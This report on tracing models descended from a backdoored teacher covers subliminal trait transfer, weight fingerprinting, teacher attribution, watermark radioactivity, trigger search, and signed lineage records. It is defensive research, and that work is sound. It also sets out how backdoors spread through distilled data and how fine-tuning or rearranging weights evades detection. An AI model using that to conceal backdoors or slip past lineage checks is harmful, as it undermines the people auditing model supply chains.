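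But the dataset always had 10,000 examples, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the teacher's share from the effect of the number of its examples. A one percent share is 100 examples in a dataset of that size and 500,000 in a dataset of 50 million. Feng and colleagues got strong transfer with 500,000 examples and full training, but all their data came from the teacher. It is unknown whether 500,000 examples would have the same effect among 49.5 million others, and Vo and colleagues list the mixing of sources as an open question.

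Even less is known about the effect of further training, such as the company's fine-tuning of S on its own code to make F. The experiments described here tested students just after they had learned from a teacher, without training them further on unrelated data. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a trait could rise sharply and then fall during training, and the French backdoor lost half its strength between two checkpoints. In both cases the students were still learning from the teacher's data, so these changes do not show how training on the company's code would affect the backdoor.

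A trait that seems to have disappeared may still be there. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the students' internal activity was still shifted from the base model's toward the original teachers'. Adding a student's shift to an untreated copy of the base model made that copy mention owls, even without the system prompt. The researchers did not test whether a model that no longer shows a trait can still pass it on to its students.

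## Finding descendants by testing models and data

Where inventories failed, responders scanned files for Log4j and the xz backdoor. An investigator with no record linking student S to teacher T could likewise examine S or its training data. The methods for doing this differ in the inputs they need and what they can detect.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
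| Comparing weights | the files of both models | copies, fine-tuned copies and merges |
| Comparing text | answers from the suspect and text from possible teachers | the teacher a student most resembles |
| Looking for a mark | answers from the suspect and the teacher's secret key | students trained on marked text |
| Testing behavior | the suspect and, ideally, the trigger | models that carry the backdoor |
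| Examining data | the dataset and the student's base model | traits the data might pass on |

### Fingerprints of weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles its base model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, uses this resemblance to find parent models that publishers have not declared. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes in about two minutes, instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes or so. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table of weights it samples, at the same positions in every model of that shape.

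The tool then measures how closely two samples *x* and *y* line up:

cosine similarity = (*x* · *y*) ÷ (|*x*| |*y*|)

The result is 1 if the samples are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons, such as how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 inconclusive.

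Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents were documented by the organizations involved. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3 percent could have done the same. The tool found no match for a model whose makers had enlarged it from 32 layers to 48. Someone who deliberately rearranges a model's weights can also defeat most of the tool's comparisons.

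The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merged model. If the hobbyist made M by averaging F and G, then each weight in M is the same mixture of the corresponding weights in F and G:

M = αF + (1 − α)G

The tool searches for the value of α that best fits the samples. For one public model with three parents, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labeled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The method also needs the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the candidate list, the tool assigned 44 percent of the mixture to a grandparent.

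A match does not show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two companies each fine-tune a model S, one producing F and the other F2. Starting from S, the changes that lead to F and F2 usually point in unrelated directions, because the companies trained on different data. Starting from F, the changes that lead to S and F2 point partly the same way, because both include undoing F's training. If the two companies' changes are equally large and completely unrelated, the cosine similarity is 0 from S and 0.71 from F. The method picks the model with the lower value as the parent. Its decisions matched the lineage declared on Hugging Face 95.3 percent of the time in a test on 176 language models from 16 families.

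Weight fingerprints could therefore link F to S, and M to F and G, even if nobody had filled in a base-model tag. They cannot link S to T if the two have different base models and so share no weights. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no method of this kind can detect distillation. If T and S both come from the public base model B, a fingerprint will show that they are related, but it will also show that they are related to every other model built on B.

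### Recognizing a teacher from its student's text

Students also pick up some of their teacher's writing habits. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether these habits can identify the teacher. They trained three versions of one language model, each on text from a different family: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Each version assigns a probability to every word of a new text. The method attributes the text to the family whose version predicts it best, after correcting for how well each version predicts text from unrelated models.

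The researchers then collected about 2,000 texts from each of six public models whose model cards name a teacher. For every model, more of the texts were attributed to the right family than to any other.

| Student's base model | Teacher's family | Texts matched to that family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude | 76.4% |
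| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini | 63.3% |

Qwen3-8B appears twice and matched a different family each time, so the method was picking up the teacher and not just the base model.

The method identifies the teacher's family, not the exact checkpoint. The two GPT students had different teachers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, and the method cannot tell those teachers apart. If only one release of T had the backdoor, a match would not show whether a student had learned from that release. New releases also cause errors. In a related test with five families, accuracy fell from 99.7 percent on the versions used in training to 84.3 percent on later ones, and to 74.3 percent when the subject matter changed as well.

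The false-alarm rate is unknown. Ko and colleagues examined models with no reported teacher, and some matched a family as strongly as the known students did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT in 90.6 percent of its texts, and MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo matched Claude in 93.8 percent. These models may have learned from the other companies' text, or they may write in a similar way. For 68 percent of Falcon3's texts and 75 percent of Granite's, none of the three versions improved on the original model's predictions. The method can therefore sometimes indicate that no family fits, but two models are too few to show how reliably it does so.

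A student's resemblance to a teacher is easier to interpret if investigators can see what the student was like before. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself, such as its base model. They measure each model's loss on a possible teacher's text, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable:

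score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

Suppose S's base model has a loss of 1.5 on text from T and 1.0 on text from another teacher, U, while S has losses of 1.2 and 0.9. Training lowered the loss by 0.3 on T's text and by only 0.1 on U's, which points to T even though S has a lower loss on U's text.

This method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained, and from ten candidates for seven public students of DeepSeek-R1. None of the other nine candidates was a DeepSeek model, so the test did not show whether the method can distinguish two releases of the same teacher.

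The investigator needs the teacher's full reasoning and the probabilities the student assigns to words, not just the student's answers. Accuracy fell to zero when the test used only R1's final answers. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so T's developer might be the only one able to run this test.

Naming the most likely teacher is also easier than deciding whether any candidate is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for that decision using other students of the same teachers. They detected 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, they never accused one of the others. When they set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, they made 5 false accusations in 19 attempts. After an alert about T, investigators could avoid some of these errors by training a few students on T's answers and using them to set the threshold.

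### Marks in the teacher's output

A teacher model's developer can watermark the model's text to make it easier to recognize. A secret key slightly influences which of several suitable words the model chooses. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can test whether a text contains more of the favored words than chance would explain. If T's developer had watermarked T's answers, it could check dataset D directly for the watermark.

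The watermark can also carry over to student models. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on marked text inherits a detectable preference for the same choices. One test runs the original training text through the student, so it requires both the text and access to the model.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, need only the student's answers. Their test works like this:

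1. The investigator collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts.
2. The teacher answers a separate set of prompts many times, once with its real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that its developer has never used.
3. For each set of answers, the investigator calculates how the weights of a small, separate model would have to change to make those answers more likely. This list of changes is called a gradient.
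4. The investigator removes the changes that are common among unmarked models, then ranks the 1,000 keys by how well their gradients match the suspect's.

The rank gives the probability of a result at least this strong if the suspect never learned from marked text:

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) ÷ 1,000

If the real key ranks first, *p* is 0.001. Using that value as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, the test detected 79 percent of 1,200 students when each marked choice depended on one preceding token, and 45 percent when it depended on three. An earlier test detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent in the same two cases. The students had 24 different designs, so the test does not require the teacher and student to share a base model.

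Conditions in a real search could be much worse. When 10 percent or less of a student's training examples carried the mark, the test did no better than chance. The test also depends on prompts about the right subject, so a negative result on one subject does not rule out that a model learned from marked data. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and with the easier kind of mark, the test flagged all 100 students that had learned from marked math solutions when the prompts came from the same collection of problems. It flagged 14 with prompts from a simpler math collection and 5 with prompts about code.

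Further training can hide the mark too. After the researchers fine-tuned students on unmarked reasoning text, the test flagged 1 percent of them, no more than chance. Only someone with the students' weights and the original training text could still detect the mark. The company's fine-tuned copy F might therefore pass a test that S fails. Light compression and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, had little effect.

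Other researchers are trying to make marks that students pick up more reliably. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a better trade-off than a standard method between the quality of the teacher's answers and the strength of the mark in its students. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers teachers that only score a student's answers rather than writing its training text. Its method places the mark in the scores, and the mark then appears in the form of the student's answers and the way the student solves problems.

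All these marks have to be in place before anyone collects the teacher's output, so if T's answers in D were unmarked, nobody can add a mark to them after discovering the backdoor. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

### Testing for the backdoor itself

Once investigators know the trigger, they can test whether a model is affected without tracing its ancestry. They would give S the same programming tasks with and without the trigger phrase and compare how often its code contains a security hole. They need the comparison because models also write insecure code by mistake.

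This does not take many prompts. In the experiment with the French backdoor, students responded to 23.5 percent of the prompts that contained the trigger. If S responded at the same rate, the chance of seeing no response in 20 triggered prompts would be 0.765²⁰, or about 0.5 percent. At a rate of 8.5 percent, that chance would be 17 percent with 20 prompts and about 1 percent with 50.

Without the trigger, the search is far harder. A three-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10¹² possibilities, and trying 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years. One shortcut researchers use is to let a model write freely in the hope that it will reproduce part of what it memorized about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts had anything to do with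 it.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, the method found a trigger in 2.16 percent of iterations. On clean models, it falsely reported one in 2 of 1,185 iterations (0.17 percent). If iterations are independent, running 100 on each model would find a trigger in 89 percent of backdoored models and falsely report one in 16 percent of clean models.

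Investigators who have a model's files can also look for unusual changes in its weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), such a test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones. Those two had unusual training settings, and adjusting for the size of each model's weight changes removed the false alarms. Six clean models are too few to establish the adjusted test's false-alarm rate, because even a test that wrongly flags 30 percent of clean models would have a 12 percent chance of flagging none of the six.

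In these studies the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. A backdoor that a student model picked up from its teacher might be weaker, as the French backdoor was, and harder to detect.

### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Investigators may know that something is wrong with T but not what it has passed on. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method for finding an inherited trait without knowing what it is. The method needs several datasets that the same teacher generated for different tasks. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the student's base model on each dataset and record how the weights change.

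Different tasks teach different skills, so the changes that reflect skills should vary widely from one copy to the next. The trait should have about the same effect every time. The method therefore favors changes that are consistent, even if they are small. In simplified form, it divides the average size of each kind of change by its variance, as in this invented example with four copies:

| Kind of change | Size in each copy | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
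|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Trait | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 200 |

The skill has four times the average effect, but the trait stands out clearly. The researchers then exaggerate the change they found and examine the model's output. In their experiments on animal preferences, the model began to mention the preferred animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

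The method always finds some consistent change, whether or not the teacher had a harmful trait, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, and someone has to interpret the result. The experiments used one base model with 7 billion weights, and the researchers left backdoors to future work. Exaggerating a backdoor might reveal nothing unless the prompt also contained the trigger.

It also starts from datasets already known to come from one teacher, so it would not help find T's unknown descendants. But investigators with access to T could generate the datasets themselves, use the method to learn which trait T passes on, and then test other models for that trait.

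Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried to find a trait in a single dataset before anyone trained on it. They ran number sequences from an animal-loving teacher model through the base model and calculated the average gradient, which here is the direction in which the data would push the model's internal activity. They then compared it with the directions that represent different animals in the same model.

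The result depended on how the teacher acquired its preference. When the researchers created it by adding a fixed shift to the teacher's internal activity, the gradient pointed toward the right animal, clearly in a small Gemma model and more faintly in a larger Llama model. When they used a system prompt instead, they found no useful signal in either model, although students trained on that data still acquired the preference. Hadley and Gultepe also concede that they probably would not have recognized any of the animals without a list of directions to compare against. A negative result from this kind of audit would therefore be weak evidence that D is safe.

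### Why most hits can be false

Even an accurate test returns mostly false hits when very few of the models it examines are descendants. Suppose investigators test 100,000 models, of which 100 descend from T. The test finds 90 percent of the descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other models:

true hits = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false hits = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 percent. Investigators would have to examine 12 flagged models for each descendant they found.

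A test that is precise in an experiment can be less precise in a search, where related models may be rarer. Li and colleagues ran an existing test that compares two models' answers to determine whether one comes from the other's base model. Its recall was 91.25 percent and its precision was 99.32 percent, but one in every 16 pairs they tested was related. These figures imply one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. If only one model in 1,000 were a descendant, the same error rates would give a precision of 69 percent. The table applies the measured rates to the 100,000 models.

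| Test | True hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Watermark, one preceding token | 79 | 100 | 44% |
| Watermark, three preceding tokens | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Comparing answers, for fine-tuned copies only | 91 | 42 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic. The watermark rates come from student models trained entirely on marked text, and a rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain.

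Lineage records can help even when they are too incomplete to identify the descendants, because they can rule out other models. A model released before the contaminated version of T existed cannot descend from it. Neither can one with a reliable and complete list of sources that does not lead back to T. Suppose such records reduce the 100,000 candidates to 10,000 or 1,000, but errors in them also eliminate a few real descendants. The same test, with 90 percent recall and 1 percent false alarms, would then give these results:

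| Models left to test | Descendants among them | True hits | False hits | Precision | Share of all 100 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 81 | 99 | 45% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 72 | 9 | 89% | 72% |

Reducing the list to 1,000 models cuts the false hits from 999 to 9 but also loses 18 true hits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed descendant would be. An empty lineage field is not a reason to remove a model, especially since most publishers don't name their training data.

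In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) infer some missing information from the configuration files that models need to run and from other tags on Hugging Face. In a study of 317,133 language models, their method predicted a model's type with 97.7 percent accuracy and its intended task with 91.3 percent. Investigators looking for students that write code could use the predicted task to set aside models that only classify text. If the errors were spread evenly, this could wrongly exclude up to nine of the 100 descendants.

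A second test also reduces false hits. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, requiring a hit on both would leave 81 true hits and about 10 false ones. Two tests that rely on writing style would probably share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a watermark and a test with the known trigger, should work better.

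Once investigators have identified S from its text or behavior, they can find F and M more easily by comparing weights, even if the makers of those two models declared nothing. They would still not know that S learned from D, or which other laboratories trained on the same dataset.

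## Recording lineage when data is generated

Testing can suggest that student S learned from teacher T, but investigators can look up the exact dataset and checkpoint only if someone recorded them when the data was generated. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, describes the same choice for developers, who can track sources as they go or search for them afterwards in a model's output.

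### Six requirements

The searches for Log4j, the xz backdoor and withdrawn datasets suggest what a record of synthetic data should provide.

| Requirement | Experience behind it |
|---|---|
| Software writes the record as it generates the data | People compiled SBOMs by hand and let them go out of date |
| The record identifies the exact teacher checkpoint | The first Log4j alert named two parts of the library, and only one had the flaw |
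| It gives the dates of use | Ubuntu used build dates to select the packages it had to rebuild |
| It includes a digest of the dataset | One KICS tag pointed to good and malicious images at different times |
| An index leads from each source to its descendants | Docker offers no way to look up the images built on a given base |
| The record outlasts the data | The license for MS-Celeb-1M disappeared with its website while copies of the data remained |

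The first requirement makes the others easier to meet. A script that collects T's answers already has the model's name, the time and the output file, but a person filling in a form weeks later may remember none of them. Package managers likewise write lock files as they work, and two SBOM tools that read these files produced identical lists.

If the teacher runs only on its developer's servers, the developer would have to send a checkpoint identifier with each answer. If it doesn't, the script should save the model name and the time and mark the checkpoint as unknown.

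The G7 guidelines on SBOMs for AI only partly meet these needs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for a digest of the model file and the date of its latest update, but it places lineage in the model's general description, alongside capabilities and limitations. A person could read there that S learned from T, but a search program would need a separate field containing T's checkpoint identifier.

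### Finding everything made from one checkpoint

Suppose T's developer replaced the checkpoint behind T's name on 15 March, while someone was collecting the answers for dataset D. The collection script could write this record:

```
item:      dataset D, version 1
digest:    SHA-256 7b1e...
source 1:  teacher T, checkpoint a90d..., 1-14 March, 45,000 answers
source 2:  teacher T, checkpoint c417..., 15-31 March, 55,000 answers
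source 3:  prompt collection P, SHA-256 33f0...
unknown:   none
status:    available
```

In June the developer announces that checkpoint c417 has a backdoor. If student S, the fine-tuned copy F and the merged model M have similar records, the query "everything made from c417" finds D in the index, then S, F and M in turn.

D's record alone is enough to find only D. D's owner can also see from it that 55,000 of the answers, those from 15 March onward, came from the bad checkpoint.

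Lost records would disrupt the search less if each new record also copied the ancestors listed in its sources' records. M's record would then list c417 directly. Suppose each record independently has a 10 percent chance of disappearing within a few years. Following the links to M requires all four records, and the chance that all four survive is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With copied ancestors, the search needs only M's record, which has a 90 percent chance of surviving. Copying does not help if D's record omitted T from the start, because every later record would repeat the omission.

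### Systems that sign records during training

Researchers have built several systems that automatically record training and sign the result. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does the training itself, so nobody has to trust the developer to report what happened. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but cannot run other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and computes digests of the inputs and outputs. It then signs an AIBOM that lists the digests, the settings and the software environment.

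Writing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds on one PC, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The larger drawback is that the platform limits users' choices, since it handles only certain TensorFlow models for tables and images. Its makers call it a proof of concept, and they assessed its security by going through types of attack and the defenses against each. The digests reveal any later change to a file, but a poisoned dataset in a valid format is still accepted. The platform also does not yet link one AIBOM to the next, so it could record that S trained on D but not help anyone trace where D came from.

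*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) does link the records. Each step in making a model produces a signed record that contains the digests of its inputs' records, and a public log stores them all. To stop a cloud provider from tampering with a step, Atlas runs it in a protected part of the processor that can prove which software is running. The prototype needs Intel processors with a feature called TDX. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning two existing language models took less than 8 percent longer with Atlas. Protection for graphics processors, which do most AI training, was still limited, and the researchers left training across several machines to future work.

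A third system can show whether a model trained on a particular piece of text. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step, then repeat a random sample of steps to see whether they give the recorded result. Checking 1 percent of the steps is enough to catch large-scale cheating. In simplified form, if repeating a false step always exposes it, a developer who falsifies *k* steps escapes with this probability:

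probability of escaping = 0.99^*k*

That is 37 percent for 100 false steps and 0.7 percent for 500. In the researchers' experiments, the system caught nearly all training-data substitutions large enough to poison a model.

An investigator with a copy of D could use such a record to check whether a laboratory had trained on D's answers under another dataset name, though reworded answers would not match. The practical version relies on a disguised program and on the assumption that the developer cannot forge or alter it. The overhead was also measured under favorable conditions, in which the system did much of its work while the processors were exchanging data.

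| System | Measured cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | about 0.4 seconds per record | short training runs on one PC |
| Atlas | under 8% more training time | fine-tuning of two language models |
| Training Witnesses | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights |

All these tests recorded a model being trained, not a teacher generating a dataset. Atlas is also designed to cover data preparation, so it could in principle record T answering the prompts as a step, with the checkpoint and prompts as inputs and D as the output. Without a record of that step, even perfect training records would trace M back only as far as D.

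### What a signature establishes

A valid signature shows that an SBOM is authentic and unaltered, but not that it is correct. CISA treats accuracy, coverage and completeness as separate questions and leaves them outside its 2026 minimum. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* identifies this omission as the main gap in the new rules.

If the maker of D signs a record that omits T, the signature is valid but the search still fails. A valid signature also doesn't show that T is safe. The backdoored xz releases, for example, came from an authorized maintainer.

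A signature from D's maker shows only what the maker claimed. One from the platform that ran the job shows what the platform recorded, which is better evidence if the platform is secure and its signing key has not leaked. Neither covers events before the job began. If someone uploads D to AIBoMGen as an ordinary file, the platform can prove which file S trained on, but not that T wrote it.

### What producers and consumers want

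Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 producers who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 consumers who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 28 percent of the producers and 31 percent of the consumers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Both groups named similar obstacles:

| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Consumers |
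|---|---|---|
| Information is scattered across sites and papers | 54% | 42% |
| The creators did not document the base model | 40% | 45% |
| Several overlapping adaptations are hard to separate | 36% | 24% |
| Models are not clearly linked to their sources | 36% | 22% |
| No standard format exists | 34% | 27% |
| Model names are inconsistent | 26% | 23% |

They differed more about remedies, though both favored standard model names. Producers also favored compulsory version numbers and a visual graph of each model's ancestry. Their choices would mostly make their own releases easier to manage. Consumers also favored a compulsory model card template and compulsory disclosure of parent models and training dependencies, which would require producers to disclose more.

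AIBOM tools were unpopular. No producer named them as an improvement, and 32 percent of producers and 20 percent of consumers expected people to resist them. One producer compared tracking every data source to counting "every grain of sand on a beach". Some consumers doubted that the tools would be accurate. When respondents suspected a flaw in a parent model, they relied more on testing their own models than on tracing dependencies. Testing may catch a visible fault, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

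Only 5 to 7 percent of the people invited took part, and the survey covered public models. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to what active open-source developers think and may not apply to companies that keep their models private.

### Labor, secrecy and paperwork

The objection about labor is well supported. About two thirds of the producers said time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully. Automatic recording would remove much of this work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points to a program, MLflow2PROV, that extracts lineage from common development tools with little effort from their users. But software cannot copy information that was never recorded. Ajibode and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is getting complete information about parent models, not producing the AIBOM. The first developers to adopt lineage records would therefore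 do the most work, because they would have the fewest existing records to build on.

Secrecy seemed to matter less to the producers, about 13 percent of whom said that competitive concerns always or often limited their documentation. But they had all chosen to publish models, and a commercial laboratory may have stronger reasons to hide which teacher it used. Replacing T's name with a digest would not hide T's identity if its weights are public, because anyone could compute the same digest from the weights and match the two.

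A laboratory could instead keep its lineage records private and search them whenever an alert identifies a bad checkpoint. If each record includes copied ancestors, the laboratory can do this without showing its records to anyone, and then warn only the customers whose models are exposed. But outsiders would have to trust the laboratory to search properly and report what it found. A contract could at least require a signed answer by a deadline.

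Some organizations would keep records only to satisfy a rule, and such records can achieve little. The AIBOMs generated from Hugging Face were formally valid, but most named no dataset. A customer or regulator could test the records by asking the developer to find all descendants of a chosen checkpoint, instead of checking for required fields.

Even a useful record may not be worth its cost to the person who has to make it. Suppose that documenting D properly takes its maker two hours. If T turns out to have a backdoor, the record will save D's maker and each of 40 other developers ten hours of investigation. If the chance of such an alert is 5 percent, the expected savings are:

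all 40 other developers: 0.05 × 40 × 10 = 20 hours

D's maker: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 hours

The record is clearly worthwhile overall, but D's maker spends two hours on it to save half an hour. The survey similarly found that when producers do less work on documentation, consumers tend to have to do more. Customers could correct the imbalance by paying for records or refusing models without them. A site such as Hugging Face could reduce the work by creating records automatically, and governments could make them compulsory.

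### What the US and the EU require

In January 2026, the White House budget office loosened US federal rules on software security. Agencies previously had to obtain a standard statement from software producers about their security practices before using certain products (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Vought (2026) ended that requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, arguing that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and they can choose to require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request.

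CISA's 2026 minimum for SBOMs has 17 data fields, up from seven in its predecessor, but it is guidance and creates no legal duty. An agency can therefore request a more detailed SBOM than before, or choose not to request one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, according to CISA's summary. CISA's own minimum for SBOMs has no extra fields for AI, and CISA refers readers to the voluntary G7 guidelines.

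### Rehearsing the search

An organization can find out whether its records work before an emergency by planting something harmless and searching for it. For example, it could train a copy of a teacher model to add the comment "checked by Marigold" to its code whenever a prompt contains an invented phrase. The rehearsal could then follow these steps:

1. A small team uses the altered teacher to generate several datasets, some of which include the phrase and the comment.
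2. The team has colleagues make students, fine-tuned copies and merged models from them, using the organization's normal tools. It keeps a secret list of everything they make.
3. It adds some common complications, such as renaming a dataset, mixing another with human-written text and deleting a student that already has descendants.
4. Some weeks later, it gives the responders only the checkpoint's identifier and starts the clock.
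5. It compares their findings with the secret list at set times.

The secret list makes it possible to measure recall. Suppose the team planted 20 descendants and got these results:

| Steps from the teacher | Planted | Found within a day | Found within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |

If the responders listed 18 items by the end of the week, their precision was 15 out of 18, or 83 percent. The organization should also check whether the five misses are related. If the four items missed at the third step all came from the one missed at the second, a single lost record caused all five misses, and fixing its cause may matter more than improving records everywhere. With only 20 items, the 75 percent is a rough estimate. Even if the misses were unrelated, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 percent.

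As a second check, the team can try the invented phrase on the organization's other models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that a mark added at creation gives stronger evidence of origin than a resemblance found later. If a model adds the planted comment, it is probably an unplanned and unrecorded descendant of the altered teacher. A model that does not add the comment may still be a descendant that never learned the behavior. To keep the marker from spreading, the team should use only internal models and delete the planted data and weights afterwards, but keep their records.

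This rehearsal measures only how well an organization can search its own systems. A partner organization could train some of the student models to test links between organizations. Two groups could also search for the same items, one with the lineage index and the other with only the model files and ordinary documentation. Comparing their recall and search time would show how much the records help, which nobody managed to measure for SBOMs during Log4Shell.
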